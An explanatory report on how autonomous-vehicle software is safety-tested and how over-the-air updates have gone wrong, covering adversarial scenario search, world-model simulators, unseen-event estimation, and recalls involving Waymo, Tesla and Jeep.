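Adaptive stress testing, an older method, uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a 2018 paper that applied it to autonomous vehicles. In a test with a pedestrian, for instance, a program controls the pedestrian one small movement at a time. It receives a reward if the car crashes and a penalty for each movement that real pedestrians seldom make. The penalty is based on the logarithm of the movement's probability, so the total penalty reflects how unlikely the whole sequence is. If the program finds two ways to cause a crash, it selects the one with the smaller total penalty. A pedestrian who walks out at a normal pace just as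 the car's view is worst, with a probability of one in 10,000, would therefore be chosen over one who sprints out, stops and runs back, with a probability of one in a billion.

Searching for critical scenarios gives engineers a plausible crash to study, but it doesn't estimate how often the car would crash overall. The search may also keep finding the same crash, so more recent methods such as *DiCriTest* (2025) look for scenarios that are diverse as well as critical.

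Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learned search with importance sampling. They trained a network to decide when a nearby simulated car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, traffic behaved as it does in recordings of real driving. The importance-sampling weights then corrected the results for the extra danger.

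Training such a network is difficult because in most moments of driving no crash is close, whatever the other cars do. These moments contain almost no information about which manoeuvres are dangerous, and they make it hard to learn from the few that do. "Dense" reinforcement learning removes them and joins up the critical moments. When Feng and colleagues tried this on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, it removed 99.3 per cent of time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

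In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in about one in 6 million tests in ordinary traffic, and in about one in 310 when the trained network controlled the surrounding traffic. Estimating the crash rate to a set precision took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 on average with the network, about 2,100 times fewer. The reported speed-ups across the experiments ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times.

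The network made crashes about 20,000 times as common but sped up testing by a factor of only 2,100, because the tests had unequal weights and each crash provided less evidence. The 91,000 tests with the network contain about 290 crashes, nearly ten times as many as the roughly 30 in 190 million tests in ordinary traffic.

Feng and colleagues also found that their tests could miss crashes. When the network learned from the same traffic it was generating, the tests underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy. But they could see the error only because they had also run about 234 million tests in ordinary traffic, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

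The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. In their paper, "unbiased" means that the accelerated tests give the same results, on average, as the ordinary simulated traffic. If that traffic lacks something real drivers do, the accelerated tests lack it too.

### What has changed since

The same group has since turned the method into a proposal for independent safety tests. It has two parts, which correspond roughly to ISO 21448's known and unknown situations. The first, like a driving test, puts the car through set scenarios, such as following another car or responding when one cuts in, at several levels of risk. The second uses importance sampling in simulated traffic to estimate the overall crash rate and look for failures that nobody predicted. An earlier version of the proposal, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous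 Vehicles* (2025), reports that the simulated traffic produces a realistic crash rate and mix of crash types. Comparing crash statistics is a better check than judging whether the traffic looks right, but it compares only totals, and real crash statistics mostly describe collisions between human drivers.

The set scenarios still matter. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A programme that tested only rare events, such as encounters with elephants or tornadoes, would miss most of these crashes.

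Other researchers have worked on the way a search goes out of date. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* points out that as a driving policy improves, its remaining failures become rarer, and a fixed set of attacks stops finding them, which is why its simulated traffic keeps adapting. In theory, the ideal attacker chooses each possible path for another car in proportion to

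(probability of the path in normal traffic) × e^(−score / τ)

where the score is how well the driving policy does against that path, and τ controls how strongly the attacker prefers paths that cause trouble. Suppose an ordinary path has a probability of 0.9 and the policy scores 10 against it, while a sudden cut-in has a probability of 0.1 and the policy scores 5. With τ = 1, the attacker chooses the cut-in about 94 per cent of the time. If the policy learns to handle the cut-in and also scores 10 there, the figure drops back to 10 per cent and the attacker moves on. Because the score includes more than collisions, the attacker can also find ways to force the car off the road.

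Like adaptive stress testing, this approach balances how plausible an event is against how much trouble it causes. It also implies that replaying the crashes found by attacking one release is an incomplete test of the next, because it shows whether engineers have fixed the old faults but the new release may have different ones.

### Simulators that learn from video

The searches described so far mostly vary how other road users move. They cannot easily produce floodwater, smoke or a burning vehicle, because someone would have to build each one into the simulator. Engineers can instead replace the conventional simulator with a world model, a neural network trained to generate what the sensors would record next, given what they have recorded so far and what the car does. If the driving software brakes in response to a generated image, the world model generates the next images as if the car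 were slowing down.

Tang and colleagues name two world models, GAIA-1 and DriveDreamer-2, that can generate rare hazards for tests. Waymo announced its own later, on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. NeurIPS's *Genie 3* describes a system that generates 24 frames a second, responds to a user's actions in real time and stays consistent for minutes.

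Waymo (2026) explains that further training taught the model to produce lidar data that matches its images. Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change what the car does, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users, or they can describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

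Older simulators that reconstruct a scene from one recorded drive have trouble when the car leaves the recorded route, because they have no data on what its sensors would detect there. A world model fills in the missing parts, which makes it useful for closed-loop tests, but those parts are guesses. In the van scenario, for example, a conventional simulator stores the pedestrian's position even when the van hides them. A world model that works only from images might drop the pedestrian or generate a different one. Specifying the position of each road user, as Waymo's engineers can, should reduce this problem.

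### Is the simulation realistic enough?

A generated scene is a good test only if the driving software responds to it as it would on the road, and a scene can look perfect to a person without meeting that standard. One way to check this is to start the world model from the first seconds of a real drive and give it the actions the real car took. Engineers then run the perception software on both the real and the generated data, and compare what it detects and when.

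Small differences can change the result. Suppose the software detects a generated pedestrian 0.2 seconds sooner than it would a real one. At 30 mph, the car travels 2.7 metres in that time. In the concrete scenario above, the car stopped a metre short of the generated pedestrian, so it would hit a real one.

This check needs a real recording to compare with. Waymo has plenty of recordings of rain, dusk and pedestrians, but probably none of an elephant on the road. In that case, engineers can only check the parts of the simulation separately, for example by comparing the generated lidar data with a scan of some other large animal. The check is weakest for the rarest events, which are the main reason for using a world model. Waymo calls its simulations "hyper-realistic", but its announcement contains example videos and no measurements of realism.

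Ten weeks after Waymo showed the simulated flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars drove into a real flood in San Antonio. Waymo has not said whether it had tested the car's software on simulated floods. If it had, either the software failed those tests and Waymo had not yet fixed it, or the tests were easier than the real flood. A useful test needs the right water depth and the right force on the car, and a video of the scene would not be enough to determine either.

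### Does a generator inherit the gaps in its data?

A generator that learns from recorded driving may be unable to produce a flood if the recordings contain none. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) similarly notes that when machine learning finds the scenarios for a catalogue, the catalogue is only as complete as the data. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that training generators on existing datasets limits how new the resulting challenges can be.

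A world model like Waymo's largely overcomes the objection as far as the appearance of rare events is concerned. Genie 3 learned from far more than driving, and many people have filmed floods and elephants. It can also combine familiar things in new ways, for example by showing the police officer waving traffic through a red light in the rain.

The objection is stronger for lidar because ordinary videos contain no lidar data. The model has to infer what lidar would record in a tornado from lidar recordings made in normal weather. The objection also applies to behaviour. Many videos show floods, but few show how drivers and pedestrians behave around a driverless car that has stopped at the edge of one.

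An engineer also has to think of a hazard before asking for a scene that contains it. Someone who types "elephant" has already thought of elephants, so the test can cover a known hazard that was never recorded, but it doesn't reveal the unknown hazards in Area 3. Chen and colleagues tried to make the choice more automatic by having a general vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, redraw the path of a nearby car to make it more dangerous. Driving policies trained against these paths had fewer crashes in difficult simulated traffic. On one map, the crash rate was 13 per cent, compared with 37 and 50 per cent for two earlier methods, though results varied widely between training runs. But a fixed rule first chose the manoeuvre from a list of six, such as a sudden brake or a U-turn, so the model could vary how a car cut in but could not add a different kind of hazard, such as a ball rolling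 into the road.

World models also don't provide p(x), the probability of a scenario on real roads, which importance sampling needs to weight each failure. Engineers can generate a tornado on request without knowing how often tornadoes occur in Phoenix. If the car fails in 30 of 1,000 generated floods, engineers can study those 30 failures, but they can't calculate a failure rate for real roads without weather records, fleet data or some other measure of how often such floods occur.

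### Putting a number on what nobody has seen

Data from the fleet can also show how much is still missing. Suppose engineers have logged 2,000 unusual encounters and sorted them into kinds, and 40 of the kinds occur exactly once. Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a kind not yet in the log:

kinds seen exactly once / encounters = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

The method goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. We can see why it works by removing one encounter from the log and treating it as the next to arrive. It would be new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 2,000 encounters.

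The exact version is nearly as short. If a kind has probability p, the chance that it occurs exactly once in n + 1 encounters is (n + 1) × p × (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 gives

p × (1 − p)ⁿ

which is the chance that the first n encounters miss this kind and the next one belongs to it. Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next encounter is new. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, sets out this identity and notes a small mismatch in the simple formula. Strictly, 40/2,000 estimates the chance after 1,999 encounters, which hardly matters here.

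The estimate is also subject to chance. *NOVA* (2026) gives a general error limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For 2,000 encounters, that limit is about 2 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself. The error will usually be smaller, because random variation in a count of 40 is about 6 either way, or 0.3 percentage points.

A bigger concern is that Good–Turing estimation treats encounters as independent, but cars in the same fleet often meet the same event. Suppose seven cars pass each strange set of roadworks on the same night. No kind of roadworks is then recorded only once, so the estimated chance of meeting a new kind is zero, even if a new kind turns up every week. Engineers can avoid this by counting all seven as one encounter.

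The 2 per cent also applies only if the next encounter comes from the same conditions as the log. It no longer applies if the fleet moves from Phoenix to a city with snow. The log includes only what the company's filter flagged as unusual, so if the filter failed to flag flooded streets, they are missing from both the 2,000 and the 40.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. It is zero if engineers put every encounter into a single kind, because nothing can then be new, and 100 per cent if they treat every encounter as unique. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) split 14 activities recorded by wearable motion sensors into 44 and then 78 finer states, and the share of situations with too little data rose each time. For driving, a sensible rule would be to separate two encounters if the car might need to respond differently to them. A company that reports such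 an estimate should also publish its categories, or outsiders can't interpret it.

A total of 2 per cent could be one fairly common kind or thousands of very rare ones. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) instead calculates how large a dataset must be to include, with a chosen confidence, every kind above a certain frequency. If one kind makes up one in 1,000 unusual encounters, the chance that a log of 2,000 misses it is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take about 4,600 encounters, and covering many such kinds at once would take more.

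A new kind of encounter need not be dangerous, since it may belong in Area 4. Pal and colleagues split a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-covered situations and on the rest, and the same sum works here. Suppose the car mishandles 0.1 per cent of unusual encounters of a known kind and 20 per cent of those of a new kind:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 0.005

The car mishandles about one unusual encounter in 200. New kinds of situation make up only 2 per cent of these encounters but cause four fifths of the failures, because the car mishandles about 20 per cent of them. Developers can get the 2 per cent figure from the log, but the 20 per cent figure has to come from tests on situations they kept out of training, as in Fail2Drive.

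## What has gone wrong after real over-the-air updates?

Some faults get past a company's tests and first appear on the road. In mid-September 2025, Waymo sent its driverless fleet a software update that made the cars worse at waiting for stopped school buses, which they can encounter on any school morning.

While children get on or off, an American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In Texas, drivers approaching a bus with these signals on must stop and stay stopped. After the update, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove past it while the signals were still on.

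### An old feature and a new forecast

Waymo's recall report to NHTSA traces the fault to two parts of the software. One was an older feature that keeps the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. For example, if the car is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out, the car should move. The other was a change, introduced in the release of 20 August 2025, to how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

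After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on. Waymo doesn't explain where the new predictions went wrong. The software may have predicted that the bus was ready to leave when its driver was still waiting for children to cross. Waymo says the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release, so the fault is a regression.

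The cars went wrong near a stopped school bus, when the older feature and the new prediction method ran together. An engineer who reviewed only the older feature would have found nothing new in it. A test of the prediction method alone could have shown an improvement, because it may have been more accurate than the old method in most traffic.

After Waymo's repair, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Nothing in Waymo's description suggests that the company went back to the old prediction method.

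### Eight weeks from the first event to the repair

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the fault and write a correction |
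| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send the correction as a hotfix, outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The hotfix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it. On the same day, a driverless Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. This may not be the event in Waymo's report, which describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and doesn't name the city. NHTSA learned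 of the Atlanta incident from the media and thought it very likely that there had been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, during which the fleet would have driven some 14 million miles. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles, a rate that would hardly show up in statistics for all driving. As with the freeway closures, calculating a failure rate requires the number of encounters. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but neither appears to have published the answer.

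Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. A rise suggests that the cars had sometimes done this before the August release. Atlanta's schools had counted nine such violations since May 2025, three months before the release, according to Education Week (2026), which doesn't date them individually. If the cars also passed buses for older reasons, fixing the new fault would not have stopped every violation.

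By 20 November, the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD complained that five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The rollout of the hotfix ran from 5 to 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software, and these violations don't prove that the hotfix failed. But the district could reasonably have read Waymo's letter to mean that the problem was already solved.

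The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. Waymo refused to suspend service and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The restriction would have suspended service for just over eight hours a day, including commuting hours. It would also have protected the students whether or not the software now worked.

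Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had fixed the software and, if so, whether it would file a recall for the fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That rate helps show how dangerous the cars were compared with other traffic, but not whether the August release had made them worse. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, quotes Waymo's acknowledgement that the cars' behaviour "should be better". The recall made no change to the cars, which had all received the hotfix by 17 November.

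### A wrong answer in January

On the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, a school bus stopped at about 7:55 am on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the road has two lanes in each direction and no divider, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

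The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. A fourth vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

The January failure appears to differ from the fault in the August release. With the August fault, according to Waymo, the car was yielding to the bus until the software gave priority to getting out of the way. In January, the software sent a query about whether the signals were on and received a wrong answer. A rule that the car must stay put for active signals can't help if the software treats the signals as off.

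The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer, what the agent could see, or whether the car would have kept waiting without an answer. It is also unclear why the software needed to ask about flashing lights and two extended stop arms in daylight. On 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo for the criteria that the software and the remote agents use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. Two days after the January incident, the district reported another, involving a bus on a route for students with special needs.

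### A majority of an undisclosed number

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will assess whether the recall repair was adequate and what caused the school bus incidents that followed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential.

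The repair may have worked even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, and nearly a year passed between that date and the query. Suppose NHTSA identified 18 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the 50 weeks that followed. Most incidents would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen from two a week to 0.4. If the same 20 incidents all happened in the first ten weeks after the repair, however, the rate would have stayed at two a week during that period. Without the dates of the incidents, outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

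Bus drivers may also have begun noticing and reporting violations that they would have missed in September, because by the winter Atlanta's schools were urging them to take extra care when they saw a Waymo car near a stop.

Waymo told reporters that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and wants further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. No citations since March would be encouraging, even though schools were closed for part of that period. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, and the first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to one.

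Waymo attributes the behaviour described in its recall to the August release, and in the January incident at least one car passed a bus after Waymo had installed the repair across the fleet. NHTSA still has to work out why the later incidents happened. The repair may have been incomplete, a later release may have introduced another fault, or the cars may have been passing buses for reasons that predate the August release. Remote agents may also have given other wrong answers. In December 2025 the agency asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, which should help it distinguish between these explanations.

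None of the reports on the school bus incidents describes an injury to a child. A Waymo car did strike a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but that collision does not appear to have involved a school bus, and NHTSA is investigating it separately.

### False braking in Teslas

A fault that affects the driver can be discovered much faster. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent release 2021.36.5.2 to a limited group of customers with early access to the beta version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. By Monday morning, it was sending out a correction.

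Tesla explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). The car has two computer chips, one of which sleeps in some parking modes to save power. After the update, the chips could lose contact with each other when the car woke up. The neural networks that processed video on the affected chip then ran irregularly and sometimes produced a negative speed for another vehicle.

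Tesla doesn't explain why this made the cars brake, but a simple calculation suggests a reason. If one car follows another 30 metres behind, both at 60 mph, the gap between them stays the same. If the software gives the car in front a speed of minus 60 mph, as though it were coming the other way, the gap appears to be closing at 120 mph, with a collision about 0.6 seconds away. The affected cars gave false collision warnings and braked automatically, so a driver close behind might have run into them. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

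Tesla attributes the errors to the communication fault and does not mention retraining. A network with unchanged weights can produce bad output if it runs at the wrong moments, so comparing only the weights before and after an update would miss this kind of fault.

Customers started reporting the braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By the evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a new release, which they tested overnight. When Tesla filed its report on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the correction.

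Turning off emergency braking also removed a protection against real collisions until the correction arrived. Tesla could accept that risk because a human driver was there to brake, but Waymo's cars had no driver to watch for school buses.

### A check that did not run

Another Tesla fault probably lasted for most of a year. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* concerns cars with version 4 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) computer, which use a neural network to detect blocked cameras. In release 2023.32.4, the software ran this network on the camera in the B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, only if the driver had switched on FSD. Drivers who used Autosteer without FSD got no warning if that camera was blocked.

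United Nations rules for steering systems require the system to give a warning and prevent lane changes while the camera is blocked. Tesla argues that there was no unreasonable risk, because the other cameras cover overlapping areas and the car combines their video to check that a lane change is safe. That may be right, but Tesla gives no test results to support it. To get official approval for its cars, Tesla also had to assess each camera in isolation, so good coverage from the others did not satisfy the rules.

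The detection network may have worked correctly whenever it ran. Engineers could have tested it on thousands of images of dirty lenses without discovering that it didn't run in some driving modes. Tesla doesn't say whether earlier releases ran it in those modes, so the omission may have been there from the start rather than introduced by an update.

Tesla corrected the fault in release 2024.26.7. The version numbers appear to give the year and week, which would put the two releases about 46 weeks apart. Tesla doesn't disclose who found the problem or when. A driver would have had little chance of noticing it, because the car also shows no warning when the camera is clear.

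### Loss of power in a Jeep

An update can make a car dangerous without changing any software that steers or brakes. In a case that involved no learned driving, owners of Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids began to report in October 2025 that their vehicles were losing power after an over-the-air update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) identifies the updated part as the telematics module, which handles the vehicle's wireless communications. Incomplete communication between this module and the processor that controls the hybrid drive could make the processor reset. If it reset while the vehicle was moving, the vehicle could lose drive power without warning.

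By 14 October, the manufacturer, FCA US, had received 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records, the earliest from 10 October. That day, NHTSA phoned the company to say it had more than 200 complaints, and Canada's transport department reported seven. Both agencies had also seen owners discussing the problem online. FCA US opened an investigation the same day and declared a safety defect two days later. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, and the company knew of no accidents or injuries.

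By 17 October, FCA US had introduced an interim measure against the loss of power and was still developing a final remedy. The company describes the interim measure as an update to its "backend policy", which was probably a change on its servers.

### Who noticed

| Update | What changed | Where the harm appeared | Who noticed | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, August 2025 | Prediction of other road users' intentions | Cars set off past stopped school buses | Waymo's own monitoring, bus cameras and the media | Eight weeks from the first known event to the end of the rollout of the repair |
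| Tesla, October 2021 | Communication between two chips | False warnings and braking | Customers, the next morning | Less than two days from the release to the start of the repair |
| Tesla, from release 2023.32.4 | When a network ran on one camera | No warning of a blocked camera | Not disclosed | About 46 weeks between the faulty release and the repair |
| Jeep, October 2025 | Telematics software | Loss of drive power | Owners | Interim measure within a week of the earliest reports |

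Drivers found the false braking and the loss of power because both were hard to miss. If even one in a hundred of Tesla's 11,704 cars had braked for no reason on the first morning, 117 drivers could have reported it that day. But a Waymo car that passes a school bus may have nobody inside, and a passenger who is looking at a phone may not notice. The district's evidence in Austin came partly from cameras mounted on the buses. Waymo's engineers could find a pattern only by comparing how often the cars passed buses before and after the release, which takes time when such events are rare.

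A fix is also easier to check when the fault is easy to reproduce. Tesla's engineers could trigger the fault by repeating a particular sequence, so they could check that the correction stopped it. Waymo's fault depended on predictions about a bus and the traffic around it, so its engineers would have had to test many arrangements to be equally confident. Waymo says it validated the hotfix before sending it out, but doesn't describe the tests.

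These four cases can't show how often updates go wrong, because companies don't file recall reports for releases that cause no trouble. They also provide little direct evidence about retraining. The Waymo case is the only one in which a changed prediction about traffic made a car drive wrongly, and Waymo's recall report doesn't specify whether that change came from new training or new code.

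## Why can a model that is better on average fail in new places?

An update can reduce a car's total number of mistakes and still make it worse at something it used to do well. Suppose engineers test an old model in 10,000 situations and it gets 500 wrong. A new model gets only 400 of the same situations wrong, but the old model handled 200 of those 400 correctly.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
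|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 |

The new model makes 500 − 300 + 200 = 400 mistakes, so its error rate is 4 per cent. Half of those mistakes are regressions. An update that corrected 100 mistakes and added none would have the same error rate, so engineers who compare only the totals can't tell the two updates apart.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the 200 new mistakes negative flips and the 300 corrections positive flips. Their negative flip rate is the share of all cases that go from right to wrong, which is 2 per cent here.

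### Training the same network twice

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They trained the same small network twice on the same data and got almost identical error rates, 30.24 and 30.29 per cent. Yet 6.44 per cent of all the images were negative flips, which the first network got right and the second got wrong. If the two networks' mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 21 per cent, so the networks shared many mistakes but not all.

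A more accurate network can still fail on images that the old one got right. When the researchers replaced the small network with a larger one, the error rate fell by 4.4 percentage points. The larger network corrected about 9.3 per cent of the images but newly failed on 4.9 per cent, or roughly one new mistake for every two corrections. Starting from the old network's weights did not prevent these negative flips.

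Their remedy, focal distillation, penalises the new network during training when its outputs differ from the old network's. The penalty is six times as heavy for images that the old network got right. This cut the negative flip rate between the two small networks from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and raised the error rate only slightly, to 30.47 per cent. However, a penalty 21 times as heavy produced more negative flips than no penalty. An exact copy of the old network would have no negative flips, but it would correct none of the old network's errors. Researchers have since tried other remedies, such as blending the weights of the old and new models, which *RAGFlip* (2026) describes.

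Negative flips are also common in software that people use. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of several language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, but it missed 365 (29.3 per cent) of the 1,245 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. For example, when asked which animal is the loudest on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

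The old model got fewer than half of the questions right, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and any new model would get some of those questions wrong by chance. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 was right about nine times in ten, and Qwen3 failed only 2.6 per cent of the problems Qwen2.5 had solved.

Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that would predict an update's negative flips, the questions that the old model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. None worked reliably across tasks and releases. They tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. In a programming test, this caught 29 per cent of one update's negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In a mathematics test with another update, a similar signal caught 27 per cent, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points because the old model got some questions wrong that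 the new one would have answered correctly. A car that kept its previous release as a fallback would have the same difficulty deciding when to use it.

### Fifty networks with the same score

Retraining can also change behaviour that no test covers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. In situations missing from the training data, a network's behaviour can depend on something arbitrary, such as its random initial weights.

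To show this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes those random choices. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 classifiers would typically be about 11 points apart. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

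Shortcut learning alone doesn't explain this result. If the training data had favoured one shortcut, all 50 networks should have learned it and failed in much the same way. More training data helped but did not remove the variation. Results from a larger model, first trained on far more images, still varied about eight times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A car maker that fits a different camera to next year's vehicles could have the same problem.

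Driving planners vary in this way too. In *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of planners trained with the same method but different random seeds had different pass/fail results on 4 to 13 of 56 simulated scenarios.

Suppose a company's current release happens to stop for fallen trees, although neither its training data nor its tests include any. The next release may have the same test scores but drive into a fallen tree. The engineers would get no warning, because they never knew that the current release could handle fallen trees.

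### When one part improves and the whole gets worse

Engineers often adjust one part of a driving system to compensate for errors in another. Suppose a perception program reports every pedestrian as one metre closer to the car than they are. Engineers tune the planner on the road until the car stops two metres from people, which means setting it to stop one metre short of the reported position. If an update then corrects the perception error but leaves the planner unchanged, the car will stop only one metre from people.

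*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It applies to a model's settings and choice of training data as well as its inputs. It can also result from a quick repair, such as training a small model to correct the output of a larger one. A later improvement to the larger model can then make the combination worse. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a system can reach a deadlock, in which improving any single part makes the whole system worse. Waymo's August 2025 release seems to have been an example, since a new way of forecasting traffic triggered an older feature near stopped school buses.

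Retraining the later parts doesn't always solve the problem, though it would in the pedestrian example. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that estimates depth from a pair of cameras and passes the result to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. They reduced the depth program's test error from 1.28 to 1.21 and then retrained the detectors. One car detector's average precision, a score out of 100, still fell from 39.91 to 38.75.

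The new depth program was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. Its average error still improved because the error measure gave more weight to nearby objects than the car detector needed.

More surprisingly, one detector's score on pedestrians fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the researchers tested it only on those within 20 metres, where depth had improved. Wu and colleagues think the detector had more trouble learning what any pedestrian looks like because its training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When the team trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth program raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

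These tests show that testing each part separately is not enough, since the depth program passed its own test. They measured only detection, so we can't tell from them whether a car would have hit anyone.

### What further training can erase

After a car drives into a flood, its maker may want to train the model further on floods. The same weights control how the car responds to floods and to everything else, so a change that helps with floods may make the car drive worse in other situations. If the new recordings contain only floods, nothing in the training prevents this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

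Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, found that models chosen for their general knowledge can lose some of it when developers train them to drive. RecogDrive, a driving model built on a general vision-language model, overlooked kerbs and rocks that the original model had recognised. The researchers selected 1,000 rare scenes to measure such losses and found substantial forgetting across a range of driving models. Retraining all the weights caused the most forgetting. Keeping most of the weights fixed reduced it, but the models then learned the driving tasks less well.

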